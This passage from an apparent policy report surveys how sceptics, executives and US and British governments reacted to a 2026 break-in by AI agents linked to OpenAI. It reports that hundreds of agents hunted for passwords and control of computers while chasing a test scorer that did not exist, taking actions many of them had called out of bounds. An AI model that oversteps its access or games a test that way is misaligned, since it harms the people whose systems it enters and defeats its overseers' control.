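The admission about precautions matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Their confidence in 2025 depended partly on companies taking precautions. If companies with every reason to be careful don't take them, the danger is greater than they supposed, however good the available methods are. They propose making companies legally responsible for what their agents do and setting standards for how the agents are run. That could work, but it depends on governments, which they had already criticised for neglecting the defences against misuse.

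They have kept their framework but changed several of the beliefs that supported it. They don't say that misalignment now worries them more than terrorists or states at cyberwar. The incidents clearly caused the change about testing and precautions, because they made those admissions in response to what happened at OpenAI. The change about hacking began earlier, in May, when they warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The break-in came two months later.

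### Other sceptics and executives

Gary Marcus still held that people read too much into these systems. At the end of August, Marcus (2026) attacked Patel's story of agent civilisations in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* and recommended a reply by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thought the incident showed a need for much better testing and isolation. Marcus had declined to rank the dangers in 2023, and he didn't rank them in this article either. The incident fits his 2023 argument rather well, because he had feared unreliable systems with too much access, and the agents did their damage while pursuing a scorer that didn't exist.

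This report does not classify Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Eric Schmidt, Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng as having changed or kept their rankings since July, because what they said before the break-in can't show how they reacted to it.

The incident bears on what some of them had argued. LeCun had argued against a takeover on the grounds that nobody would build an AI system with a drive to dominate. The agents didn't need such a drive to look for passwords and control of computers. They did so because these seemed useful for passing a test, a possibility that his comparison with orangutans had left out. Ng's evidence was that GPT-4 never chose the disastrous option he offered it. Hundreds of agents in 2026 chose an option that many of them had described as out of bounds. That option was far less terrible than starting a nuclear war, so Ng could still call extinction by accident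 very unlikely, but he would need a better experiment to support that claim.

Schmidt would have less to revise, since he had already co-authored a paper that called loss of control a severe threat. In May, two months before the break-in, Hassabis had said that society should treat the next year of agents as a practice run for AGI.

### Governments

The British institute has "security" in its name and a list of misuse threats to study, but its 122 runs show that it also looks for misalignment. The count of unsanctioned actions doesn't establish which danger is greater, or whether British ministers have changed their minds since Peter Kyle wrote in 2025 that both deserved attention.

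The incident led to many investigations in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, some acting jointly and others, including Alabama's and Montana's, alone. The officials disagree about what they are investigating, much as the experts do. Alabama and Montana announced inquiries into a data breach, as a state would with any careless company, while Senator Josh Hawley's announcement referred to the existential risk of AI products. At Amodei's hearing in 2023, Hawley had said the real nightmare was control by a few corporations. His emphasis has changed since then, and the break-in is the obvious cause.

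President Trump's position has stayed roughly the same as in his administration's 2025 plan. He has played down the wider worries about AI and warned that strict rules could slow the country's progress and let China catch up, InfoCom reported.

Even so, his government moved in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that makes most sense if AI systems can do harm without orders. A government that had lost track of an agent could use the hotline to warn the other side before anyone retaliated, while one that had ordered an attack would have little use for it. Amodei praised the move in a footnote.
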